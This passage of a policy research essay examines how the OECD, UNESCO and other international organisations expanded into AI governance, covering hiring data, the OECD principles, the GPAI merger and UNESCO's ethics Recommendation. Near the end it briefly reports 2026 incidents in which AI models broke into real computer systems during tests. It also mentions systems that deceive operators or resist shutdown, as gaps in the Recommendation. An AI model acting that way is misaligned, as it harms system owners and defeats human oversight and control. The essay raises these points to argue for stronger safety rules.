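The climate results are similar but less stable. Organisations expanded into climate work around the negotiation of the 2015 Paris Agreement if their lead state had begun to talk more about climate. After Donald Trump won the American election in 2016, development organisations led by the United States reduced climate's share of their advertised work by about 26 points. The fall across all American-led organisations was under 9 points and not statistically significant. The estimated Paris effect dropped from about 55 points in an October 2025 draft, Liu (2025), to about 14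 in a January 2026 version, Liu (2026). The AI estimate barely changed, from about 25 to 23.7.

### Did the money come first?

The hiring data show when organisations changed direction but not who initiated the change. A government might have paid for the new jobs with earmarked money, in which case the staff were doing work the donor had chosen. To check, Liu matched the advertisements to 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, covering 90 organisations. If donors were driving the expansion, hiring should rise after earmarked money does. Liu found no such pattern one, two or three years after the money arrived. The October draft also shows eight organisations, among them the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, in which climate work grew before earmarked funding did.

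This result directly addresses the second question of the initiative test, whether money precedes or follows the activity. The analysis covers only climate change, because most earmarked money goes to development work, and nobody has run the same test on AI. The analysis would also miss cases where a donor informally promised money before the hiring began and paid later, or where a government gave instructions in a meeting without attaching money. The result is fair evidence that earmarks did not start the move into climate, but only weak evidence about AI.

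### How much of the increase was AI?

Liu combined AI with telecommunications because there were too few AI jobs to study alone. Across all organisations, AI's share of advertised work never rose much above 0.15%. For comparison, the UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* classed 1.7% of British job advertisements from 2021 to 2023 as related to AI, although it used a broader definition.

An increase of 23.7 points is hard to reconcile with such a small total. A few small organisations may have hired many AI specialists without moving the overall average, but there is no separate estimate for AI that would show this. The telecommunications category also covers the internet and postal services, so much of the increase may be ordinary digital work. Liu suggests that states may have responded to AI by regulating telecommunications more broadly without mentioning AI. That is possible,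 but the data cannot distinguish any resulting hiring from hiring unrelated to AI.

Small organisations also make the estimate noisy. Only three of the 48 organisations that expanded are among the 30 largest advertisers. The others averaged at most about 16 advertisements a quarter, and many must have published far fewer. In a quarter with four advertisements, a single telecommunications job changes an organisation's telecommunications share by 25 percentage points.

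A simpler analysis in the appendix compares each group only with its own past. Its estimates of the immediate jump range from 10.7 to 27.8 points, depending on the period, and none reaches twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance. The direction of the main result is credible, but I would not rely much on its size.

### Which governments cared about AI?

The United States, China and Indonesia all mentioned AI at the General Assembly, but Liu overrode the speech-based measure for them, judging that they had not become more interested in governing AI globally. Liu reasoned that the United States preferred domestic and voluntary rules, China accepted international governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly asking for a fairer share for developing countries.

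These judgements are open to dispute. If China wanted AI governance to run through the UN, that seems a reason to expect UN staff to expand rather than stay put. Both large powers also soon sponsored General Assembly resolutions on AI, the United States in March 2024 and China in July, according to the list of UN actions in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Liu finished collecting data in March 2024, so the resolutions came too late to explain the hiring. But governments negotiate such texts for months, so the American one suggests that the United States was already interested in 2023.

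How the United States is coded matters because it is the largest economy in many global organisations. If it were coded as having prioritised AI, dozens of bodies that showed no significant increase would move into the group expected to expand. The average effect would then probably shrink, though Liu does not report that calculation.

Without the three countries, the group that expanded is almost entirely European, apart from a few members such as the International Criminal Court and the Commonwealth Secretariat. Germany has the EU's largest economy, so by Liu's rule it is the lead state for nearly all EU agencies. Most of the group therefore depends on how Germany's speeches changed, yet the margins of error are calculated as if the organisations were separate cases. Anything else that led European agencies to hire digital staff in 2023, such as new EU rules for online services, would look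 the same in the data as a response to a lead state's interest in AI.

Liu's October draft reports no significant increase at US-led organisations that had EU countries or Britain as members. This suggests that having interested European members was not enough by itself to produce an increase, but it does not rule out a cause specific to EU institutions.

### Other counts of AI work

No other study appears to have measured AI staffing or budgets across international organisations. The alternatives count projects or documents.

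ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2024, up 80% from 406 the year before. The increase was mostly among organisations that Liu places in the group with no significant change. The two findings are compatible because UN bodies report their own projects, six of the 53 contributing bodies were reporting for the first time, and a project may need no new staff. Many of the projects also use AI in existing work rather than govern it. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), for example, covers tools such as automated translation and forecasting for humanitarian aid.

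*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) analyses 13 AI policies, guidelines and regulations that major supranational bodies issued between 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from the EU, and one each from the OECD, UNESCO and the UN. One text can take years of work and influence dozens of governments, so the number of documents is a poor guide to how many people a secretariat has working on AI.

Newer hiring data would be hard to interpret because the UN system has been shrinking. Devex, in *UN job postings are down 43%. Where are the remaining opportunities?*, found that UN jobs advertised on its site fell by 43.3% after the United States froze foreign aid in January 2025. In *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, FICSA, a federation of UN staff unions, describes preliminary findings that the UN system's workforce shrank by roughly 12% between 2024 and 2025. If an agency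 stops advertising humanitarian jobs but still advertises two AI jobs, AI's share of its advertisements rises even though the agency is hiring no more AI staff than before. Anyone extending Liu's study past 2024 would need to report the number of AI jobs as well as their share.

### Do the four secretariats fit the theory?

Liu writes that the analysis excludes organisations whose core work is AI or telecommunications. But the appendix lists ITU among those included, along with the OECD, UNESCO and the UN, and puts all four in the group whose lead state did not prioritise AI.

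| Body | Largest economy among members in November 2022 | Did the lead state prioritise AI? Latest version | October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | United States | No | No |
| UNESCO | China | No | Yes |
| ITU | United States | No | No |
| UN | United States | No | No |

UNESCO's classification changed between versions of Liu's paper because the rule for choosing a lead state changed. The October draft used headquarters location, voting shares and the largest donor, while the latest version uses the size of the economy. Liu's overall estimate hardly changed, which is reassuring about the average, but the theory now predicts the opposite for UNESCO.

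On the latest coding, none of the four should have expanded into AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet all of them were doing substantial work on AI by 2024. One explanation is that some had started earlier. Liu's October draft shows that the OECD and UNESCO were already advertising AI jobs before November 2022, and a method that looks for a jump after that date does not count this early start.

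The increases may also have been too small to detect. In the simpler before-and-after analysis, the standard error for organisations without an interested lead state ranges from 5.6 to 10.1 points. If the OECD had shifted 3% of its recruitment to AI, that would have been a large new programme, but the analysis could not have distinguished it from noise. The lack of a significant effect in this group therefore doesn't rule out an increase. Liu also reports the two groups' results separately and does not directly test the difference between them.

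The single label used to code American policy may also be wrong for particular organisations. A government can dislike a global regime for AI and still want the OECD to write principles that suit it. If that was the American position, the OECD's expansion fits Liu's theory well, but the label hides this. If the United States was indifferent or opposed to the OECD's work, the expansion is a counterexample. The hiring data cannot settle this because they don't show what American officials wanted from each organisation when the work began.

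UNESCO is the hardest of the four to explain by American priorities. It did much of its early work on AI after the United States left at the end of 2018 and before it returned in July 2023. Staff may have hoped that work on AI would help bring the United States back, or they may have been responding to China, Japan or the European members. UNESCO's earlier move into bioethics suggests that they may also have needed no powerful sponsor.

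## How did the OECD come to write the first intergovernmental AI principles?

OECD documents and a former director's account show some of what American officials wanted from the organization's work on AI. Liu's hiring data could not show this.

### From a forum to a Recommendation

Andrew Wyckoff ran the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate for more than a decade, according to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*. His account in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) begins in April 2016 in Takamatsu, Japan, where technology ministers from the G7, a club of seven large industrial democracies, proposed international governance of AI for the first time. That November, the OECD devoted its Technology Foresight Forum to AI, and in 2017 it held a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Staff also began measuring AI activity and cataloguing what governments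 were doing about it. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists this early work without mentioning any instruction from the Council.

The first decision by governments in that note dates from May 2018, when the Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group on AI principles, aiming to draft a Recommendation the following year. Delegates of member governments oversee the OECD's digital work through this committee. More than 50 people joined the group, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities, civil society and technical bodies. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee developed a draft from the group's final paper, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the text at a special meeting in March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

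The expert group looks similar to UNESCO's bioethics committee, but it included government officials alongside the outside experts, and it began work after governments had agreed to aim for a text.

In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the OECD's language now had the political support of two governments that had no vote on it. Japan chaired the G20 that year, as it had chaired the G7 in 2016.

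In the Recommendation, the Council also instructed the committee to write practical guidance, run a forum for exchanging information and report back within five years. In February 2020 the OECD launched an online policy observatory and a standing network of experts. In March 2022 the committee created the Working Party on AI Governance, a group of government delegates that deals only with AI.

### Growth, innovation and trust

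The Recommendation has two halves. The first sets out five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half recommends that governments invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

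Human rights have a prominent place in the text, but the preamble's case for action begins with an economic argument. According to this argument, AI can raise productivity and well-being only if people adopt it, and they will adopt it only if they trust it. Governments therefore need to make AI trustworthy while preserving the incentive to innovate. The preamble also refers to turning trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

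This made AI a natural subject for the OECD. An earlier version of the preamble, in a copy of the OECD (2023) text, opened by listing the organisation's existing standards on multinational companies, privacy, cryptography, public data and digital security. Littoz-Monnet would call this naturalisation. The OECD's claim to AI was stronger than UNESCO's had been to genetics, though, because the OECD had a long record in the field. Digital Watch's *Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* traces the AI principles back to the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines.

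An economic framing makes some risks easier to overlook. When ministers revised the text in May 2024, they added explicit language on intentional misuse, disinformation and the environment. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, which comes closest to addressing loss of control of AI. The Recommendation still doesn't cover military AI, set a level of danger at which a developer should hold back a model, or assign anyone to check what developers do.

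Some governments noticed the gap. For a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) asked adherents, the states that have signed up to the Recommendation, about advanced AI. Several replied that the principles were useful but not sufficient, and that regulation was also needed. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against the risks of frontier systems, the most capable ones. According to the report, "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but the chart behind this finding draws on only seven replies, at a time when there were 46 adherents.

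The same report presents the Recommendation as a success. By January 2024, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, and the report finds that most of these strategies have much in common with the principles. This is weak evidence of influence, because almost any AI strategy will promote research and skills, and because the committee responsible for the Recommendation produced the report. Stronger evidence is that some countries, including Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, reported that their strategies draw on the principles.

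### How one definition spread

The OECD's influence shows most clearly in its definition of an "AI system". A law on AI has to specify which software it covers, and the 2019 Recommendation already contained a definition that legislators could use. The OECD Council rewrote that definition on 8 November 2023.

An OECD blog post explains the changes. The old definition referred to "human-defined" objectives, whereas the new one allows for implicit objectives, because a language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback, without anyone programming them directly. The drafters added "content" to the list of outputs to clarify that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. They also recognised that some systems keep changing after release.

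Member governments were already preparing the five-year review, but agreed to update the definition urgently rather than wait for the review to finish. One reason, according to the blog post, was that the timing would help align the definition with rules under discussion in the European Union (EU) and Japan, and so strengthen the OECD's "foundational position in the international AI governance landscape". The post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

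The EU was then negotiating its AI Act. In *Recital 12* of the Act, legislators explained that their definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, so as to provide legal certainty and encourage convergence. The result is very close to the OECD's text:

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
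| How it works | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words as OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Same four outputs as OECD, 2023 |
| Environment | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
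| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | A system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The EU kept wording on autonomy that the OECD had just dropped. The OECD's drafters thought the old phrase might suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time, when they meant that some systems have more autonomy than others. The EU also included autonomy in the sentence that defines an AI system, whereas the OECD covers it in a separate sentence about how systems differ. A lawyer could therefore argue that a system needs some autonomy to fall under the EU law, but not to meet the OECD definition.

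The same wording may also cover different software. The full recital, as the European Commission publishes it, excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The OECD post lists rules among the inputs from which an AI system can infer, and states no such exclusion.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took the definition in its 2024 treaty on AI from the OECD's November 2023 revision, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The drafters cited the quality of the OECD's work and the value of common terms across countries. Judging by the text in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, they made one small change to the main sentence, writing that outputs "may" influence an environment instead of "can".

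The matching wording shows that the text was reused, but not that OECD staff persuaded anyone to use it. Many of the same governments took part in all three negotiations, and the European Commission takes part in the OECD's work. The OECD also revised its definition with the EU's law in mind, so the influence probably ran both ways. The definition only sets out what counts as AI. It covers both a film recommender and the most capable model in the world, so legislators worried about advanced AI still have to decide which systems need stricter rules.

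### The partnership that moved in

Meanwhile, Canada and France, which chaired the G7 in 2018 and 2019 respectively, jointly proposed an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. According to Wyckoff, both countries saw it as a check on the free-market American approach, and every G7 member except the United States supported it at the 2019 summit in Biarritz.

The Trump administration changed its mind about the panel in 2020. Wyckoff writes that it wanted to influence the panel and build a coalition that would isolate China. It disliked how much the name resembled the climate panel's, so the new body became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The administration also supported putting the secretariat at the OECD and suggested basing the partnership on the OECD principles. GPAI started work in June 2020 with 15 members.

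The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris organised the experts and most of the substantive work. Other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Governments also found it almost impossible to give money to a centre belonging to another government, and the uncertain budget led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff thought the worst problem was confusion about GPAI's purpose. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy in places like the OECD and that GPAI should only develop practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing the same kind of practical work, including a scheme for classifying AI systems. The OECD was now competing with the organisation it hosted, roughly as the theory of organisational niches would predict.

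The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Negotiations over a new one failed, and members extended the old agreement by six months. At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, GPAI's ministers had pledged to strengthen its "unique and independent identity", according to the July 2024 declaration (GPAI, 2024). By the time of that declaration, they had agreed to merge GPAI into the OECD's AI work.

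GPAI (2024) describes its merger with the OECD in a concept note. A working group that began with 18 members met five times and offered a choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership on 7 March 2024. The GPAI secretariat then drafted the terms at the members' request. The Executive Council approved them on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, with silence counting as consent. GPAI and the OECD announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

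The main terms were:

- All 38 OECD members and GPAI's six other members (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) take part on an equal footing and decide by consensus, including on new members.
- The OECD provides the secretariat, and its rules govern meetings, budgets and the programme of work.
- GPAI's experts and the OECD's network form a single expert community.
- The national centres, now including one in Tokyo, sit on the steering group, which prepares decisions but does not take them. In the plenary, where governments decide, they are observers.
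- Most of the money comes from the OECD's core budget. Members that do not pay into it owe an annual fee, initially €20,000, compared with the €54,000 that GPAI members had been paying.

### What the OECD gained

The merger brought in very little money. Six fees of €20,000 come to €120,000 a year, while Wyckoff estimates that a new international AI body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year. But the merger gave the staff a more central position. They now draft outlines and reports, organise events and propose databases for 44 countries. They can also invite experts to balance the ones that governments nominate. Governments, through the plenary, must approve any report before it appears under the GPAI name, but much of what they consider will have started with the OECD's staff.

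The merger also ruled out a rival secretariat. Experts can still pursue projects outside the agreed programme, but only under a separate "affiliated" brand and without money from the partnership's budget.

Wyckoff defends the result as a practical fix that gives members more say than they had under the two founding countries, makes funding steadier, and lets GPAI's work feed directly into OECD recommendations. He also argues that the new body is diverse enough to answer the charge that the OECD is a rich countries' club, and small enough to act quickly. Wyckoff ran the directorate that did much of this work, so his favorable account of the OECD is unsurprising. The details about GPAI's failings are more credible, because the failed hosting talks and the change in funding also appear in GPAI's own concept note.

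Others have doubted whether the OECD is the right place for global governance of AI. Before the merger, an article from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, argued that none of GPAI, the OECD, the ITU and UNESCO was ready to take it on. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, had called for a lead international body on AI policy, and accepted that governments might adapt an existing body instead of founding a new one. The merger concentrates work in one place, as they wanted, but it gave the OECD no new power to regulate. China, which is essential to any global arrangement on advanced AI, is also not an OECD member.

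### The OECD's position in late 2026

The partnership has continued to grow slowly. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing it to 46 members by the OECD's count. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission is hard to reconcile with the description of GPAI as a group of like-minded democracies. GPAI (2024) had reaffirmed democracy and human rights as its members' shared values in the Belgrade declaration of December 2024, months after the merger.

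The Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the EU, after the 2024 revision, according to the OECD (2024). The next report on how governments are carrying it out is due by 2029. The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents and supports the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, so its staff can keep working on AI without another vote by ministers.

The size of the operation is harder to establish, because the concept note on the merger gives no staff numbers or total budget. The expert network grew from about 50 people in 2018 to more than 400 by early 2024, but its members are outside advisers, not employees. Voluntary contributions fund at least part of the work. Germany has led and supported a programme on AI, jobs and skills since 2020.

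### Staff initiative or state direction?

The OECD's record offers modest evidence that staff acted before a governing body asked them to, which is the first question of the initiative test. The forum and the conference came before the committee's decision of May 2018, and by then the OECD had done two years of work on the subject. But the G7 ministers had raised the issue before the forum, so staff who followed the interests of the OECD's largest members would have seen that a demand was coming.

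There is little evidence about how the AI work was funded. Germany's programme began after the Recommendation, which fits a pattern of activity first and earmarked funding later, but it was only one part of the work. The documents do not show who paid for the forum and the conference. The merger shifted costs onto the core budget, to which all OECD members contribute. This suggests broad consent among governments rather than a single donor buying a programme.

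There is no sign that OECD staff went beyond what a powerful member wanted. The United States preferred the OECD to the Franco-Canadian panel and helped steer GPAI towards the OECD. Without a conflict between them, it is unclear whether the staff or the United States was leading.

The Council's instructions in 2019 created years of work for the staff, but the published history does not record who proposed them. It credits the draft to the experts and the committee. The record is clearer for the merger with GPAI, whose secretariat, already housed at the OECD, wrote the terms that made the OECD's role permanent. However, it did so after governments had chosen that option, and one member sent the draft back for firmer language on equal status and control of the budget.

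The opposing explanation is that G7 governments wanted a forum of like-minded countries and simply picked the OECD. Much of the evidence for this comes from Wyckoff, who calls the G7 meetings of 2016 and 2017 the catalyst for the principles. Former officials usually have reason to play up their organisation's initiative, so Wyckoff's crediting governments carries some weight. But international officials also like to present their work as a service to members.

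The counter-argument explains the later steps better than the first ones. Governments could choose the OECD in 2018 partly because its staff had already organised the meetings and begun the research. But that work became a standard, and GPAI later became part of the OECD, because powerful members, above all the United States, wanted both outcomes. This fits Liu's theory, although Liu coded the United States as not having prioritised AI.

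## How did UNESCO make AI a question of ethics?

UNESCO justified its work on AI by appealing to ethics, while the OECD appealed mainly to economic growth. UNESCO already had staff working on the ethics of science, but in 2017 they were few and had little money.

### The ethics programme in 2017

UNESCO commissioned an outside consultant to evaluate its bioethics and ethics of science programme (UNESCO, 2017). The headquarters section had six staff. Another twelve staff in field offices covered the programme, but only one, in Montevideo, worked on bioethics full-time. The General Conference approved just under $7 million for the programme for 2016–2017, and UNESCO then reduced this to $5.6 million. Staff costs were $3.9 million, which left $1.7 million for two years of activities.

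UNESCO's programme on the ethics of science and technology, which later took up AI, had done worse than its bioethics programme. In 2013, after the United States and Israel had stopped paying their dues, the Executive Board graded UNESCO's programmes to decide where to cut. Bioethics received an A, while the ethics of science and technology received a C and a quarter of the two programmes' joint budget. Its spending on activities had already fallen from about $881,000 in 2010–2011 to $125,000 in 2012–2013. When UNESCO merged the two sections, only one person from the science and technology section moved to the new one.

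Spending on bioethics activities also fell, by almost 80% in 2012–2013, but then largely recovered. Langlois's finding that UNESCO protected the bioethics budget therefore holds only over the longer run.

The programme had a panel of 18 outside experts, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which UNESCO had set up in 1998. The evaluation found that writing international standards drove the programme, and staff then built training and advice around each standard. In 2017 they were preparing new texts on climate change and on scientific researchers, not on AI. Managers answered several of the evaluation's other recommendations by pointing out that they lacked the staff or the money. A new standard was probably one of the more affordable projects still open to them, because outside experts would do much of the drafting.

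### From a preliminary study to a formal mandate

By March 2019 a COMEST working group had finished a preliminary study on the ethics of AI, in which it recommended an international standard. According to UP Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), which reproduces a UNESCO press release, the Executive Board would receive the study in April, as the start of a dialogue with member states meant to lead to a new standard. UNESCO was therefore publicly working towards a standard before the Board had received the study.

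In November 2019 the General Conference adopted resolution 40 C/37, which instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI and submit it two years later. The resolution gave UNESCO a formal mandate for work already within its operational scope. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, congratulated UNESCO on taking up what he called "a critical frontier issue for the whole UN system", according to IFACCA's *Major progress in UNESCO’s development of a global normative instrument* (2020).

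Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. The group worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May, according to the cover note to the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2020).

Other UN bodies commented on the work in July. UNESCO also led the drafting of these comments to its own experts, in a group that included ITU, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group*. Gabriela Ramos, who headed UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, moderated the meeting on the comments.

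The experts completed a revised draft in September 2020, and governments then negotiated the text. The second session of an intergovernmental meeting approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

### What changed after the experts' draft

The differences between UNESCO's *First Draft* of September 2020 and its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) give some idea of what governments wanted. But neither text shows who proposed a change, and staff may have made some of the changes before governments met.

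| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ethical issues related to AI | Only those issues "within UNESCO's mandate" |
| Legal weight | States apply the provisions | States apply them "on a voluntary basis" |
| International law | States should develop an international legal framework for cooperation | No such provision |
| Comparison of countries | UNESCO can publish a comparative index | No index |
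| Method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems | "Globally accepted" | "UNESCO methodology" |
| Other UN bodies | Names ITU and many others as partners | UNESCO respects their mandates and avoids duplicating their work |
| Grounds of discrimination | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Omit both, add race, colour and descent, and end with "any other grounds" |
| Monopolies | States should intervene against them | States should take steps to ensure competitive markets |
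| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No specific provision | AI systems should not be used for either |

Several of these changes limited what UNESCO's staff could do. An index would have let them compare governments publicly, and a "globally accepted" method would have implied that every country ought to use it. The limit on scope and the promise to avoid duplication suggest that some governments, or other UN agencies, feared mission creep. The adopted text still describes UNESCO as having "the vocation to be the principal United Nations agency" for promoting the Recommendation.

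The experts had also listed the AI work of the OECD, the EU, the G7 and the Council of Europe. The adopted text replaces this list with a general reference to existing initiatives. Most UNESCO members don't belong to the OECD, and some may have been reluctant to endorse standards they had not helped write.

The negotiations also made the experts' draft stricter in some ways. Besides the line on surveillance, they added a recommendation to protect whistleblowers and ruled out AI uses that do disproportionate harm to the environment. They also added that a government should prohibit the use of a planned system if it finds that the system would violate the government's human rights obligations.

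Human rights also became more prominent during drafting. In the version that UNESCO (2020) circulated in July, responsible innovation rested on "moral values and ethical reflection". By September the experts had put human rights ahead of both, though their draft still warned against equating ethics with law or human rights. The adopted text dropped that warning. This matters because states have legal obligations on human rights but can disagree about ethics without breaking any law.

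The experts' draft called on UNESCO to develop a method for assessing how ready each country is to apply the Recommendation, a method for ethical impact assessment, and ways of evaluating national policies. These were the main tasks for UNESCO's staff, and all three remained in the adopted text after negotiations, although it limits help with the first two to "interested" member states.

### A "unique mandate"

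In the foreword to a brochure (UNESCO, 2023), Ramos justified the work by citing both the "unique mandate" under which the Social and Human Sciences Sector had supposedly led international work on the ethics of science for decades and "a clear mandate by our Member States". The first implies that AI already fell within UNESCO's mandate, while the second refers to an instruction governments gave in 2019. UNESCO's *Reflections on the Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies on the first, presenting the organization's leadership on AI ethics as part of its mandate in the social and human sciences.

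UNESCO presented AI as a natural part of its existing mandate, as it had with bioethics. The Recommendation opens by recalling UNESCO's constitutional duty to further human rights through education, science and culture, all of which AI affects. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't make the mandate unique, because many other organisations deal with human rights and AI affects the work of nearly all of them.

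The framing also gave each part of UNESCO a reason to take an interest. The adopted text, UNESCO (2021), explains why AI matters to education, science, culture, and communication and information, which it calls UNESCO's central domains. It then makes recommendations in 11 policy areas. In education, for instance, it recommends that governments teach AI ethics and set strict requirements for systems that monitor pupils or predict their behaviour. In culture, it recommends that they examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect endangered languages, and make sure recommendation algorithms help people find local cultural works.

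The experts' draft had only ten policy areas. The eleventh, on communication and information, covers freedom of expression, content moderation and the media. It expanded on passages scattered through other chapters of the draft and gave UNESCO's communication sector its own chapter.

Gender was already one of UNESCO's two organisation-wide priorities, but the 2017 evaluation had found little sign of it in the ethics programme. The Recommendation has a chapter on gender, under which governments should set aside public money for women and girls in technology. Under its chapter on the environment, governments and companies should measure and reduce AI's energy use and carbon footprint. The OECD's Recommendation covers both subjects far more briefly.

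The Recommendation's breadth probably helped it win support, since almost any ministry could find something it wanted in the text. The disadvantage is that it sets few priorities. Its 141 numbered paragraphs mix provisions on safety with advice on museums, toy robots and intellectual property.

### What it contains on severe risks

Governments adopted the Recommendation a year before the release of ChatGPT, and most of it deals with harms that were already familiar, such as biased algorithms and job losses. Several provisions would still apply to the most capable systems:

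- Humans should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or may involve life and death.
- Developers should test systems that could threaten human rights before releasing them, in real-world conditions if necessary.
- Governments should work with researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
- Governments and international organisations should develop standards with measurable, testable levels of safety, and fund research on safety risks.

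An agreement on advanced AI would need something like the safety standards in the last provision, but the Recommendation does not set their levels or assign anyone to write them.

Its treatment of human control is also limited. Under the text, people may hand decisions to AI systems for efficiency but remain responsible for the results, which assumes that they can take back control when they want to. The text does not mention systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down. It discusses a long-term danger that AI will challenge people's sense of their own agency and worth, which concerns self-understanding more than physical safety.

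The Recommendation also sets no level of capability at which a developer should take extra precautions, and imposes no duty to warn other governments of a dangerous incident. It encourages testing in real-world conditions but has no provision for containing a system during tests. The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests illustrate this gap.

Military AI nearly disappeared from the text. The experts' draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The adopted version replaced this with "dual use" and with security and policing, and added the aim of stimulating the peaceful use of AI.

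Some critics find the Recommendation incomplete for other reasons. *Do Ethics in AI Still Matter?* (2025), an essay in a journal on faith and international affairs, calls it valuable but argues that it should represent more ethical traditions, including religious ones. Adding them might give the text more legitimacy but would not supply the missing safety provisions.

### Who paid, and the American withdrawals

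The Recommendation gave UNESCO's staff new work but no budget for it. By 2023 they were testing the two assessment methods, setting up networks of experts and preparing an observatory. They had also held the first of a series of global forums on AI ethics, in the Czech Republic.

Donors probably paid for part of UNESCO's work on AI ethics. The EU had already funded about $633,000 of the ethics programme's projects between 2014 and 2017, none specifically on AI. *Review of management and administration*, the UN Joint Inspection Unit's report on UNESCO (Goitsemang, 2026), found that a growing dependence on earmarked funding had skewed the organisation's priorities. Governments also support the ethics programme in kind, for example by hosting meetings. It is unclear how much each donor has contributed to the AI work, so it is hard to tell whether any of them shaped it.

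The United States contributed little money to the Recommendation and played little part in negotiating it. It stopped paying its UNESCO dues in 2011 and announced its withdrawal in October 2017. It was outside the organization from the end of 2018 until 10 July 2023, so it had no vote on the 2019 resolution or the final text.

The United States' return to UNESCO did not lead to much visible engagement. In June 2025 UNESCO held its third forum on AI ethics in Bangkok, with more than 1,000 participants and 35 ministers. Neither the United States nor China sent a government delegation, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also stayed away. UNESCO had paid for the reporter's trip, so the article is unlikely to have exaggerated the absences. A UNESCO official said the forum was "not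 a talk shop", but to influence the most advanced AI systems UNESCO needs the governments and companies that control them, and most of these were missing.

In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again in December 2026. UNESCO's two spending scenarios for 2026–2027 differ by $75.4 million, or about 12% of the higher figure. The difference covers all the departing states, so the American share is smaller. Goitsemang expects the most damage where American support has mattered most, such as in education, cultural heritage and freedom of expression. AI is not among these examples, so the AI programme may be less exposed, but it could still lose money if UNESCO spreads the cuts across all its work.

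Khaled El-Enany of Egypt, who succeeded Azoulay as Director-General in November 2025, has to decide how to distribute those cuts. Their effect on the AI work depends largely on whether he counts AI as part of the core mandate to which some member states want UNESCO to return. The inspectors' 13 formal recommendations offer little guidance, because they concern governance, staffing and partnerships and do not rank the programmes. It is unclear whether the change of leadership has altered the AI work.

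### Who wanted the Recommendation?

The evidence that UNESCO acted before its member states asked it to is stronger than the equivalent evidence for the OECD. COMEST recommended a standard, and UNESCO announced that it was working towards one, months before the General Conference called for it. COMEST's members are outside experts, but UNESCO created the commission and UNESCO staff run its secretariat. Governments may have encouraged the study in private, but in the published record the proposal moved from the experts to the Executive Board and then to the General Conference, much as it did in bioethics.

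The funding evidence is weaker. The study began in a programme with a small regular budget and a history of cuts, which counts against the idea that a rich donor ordered it. The lack of funding also suggests a motive, since a prominent new subject could bring money and attention back to a section that had lost both. However, nothing in the evaluation shows that staff thought this way.

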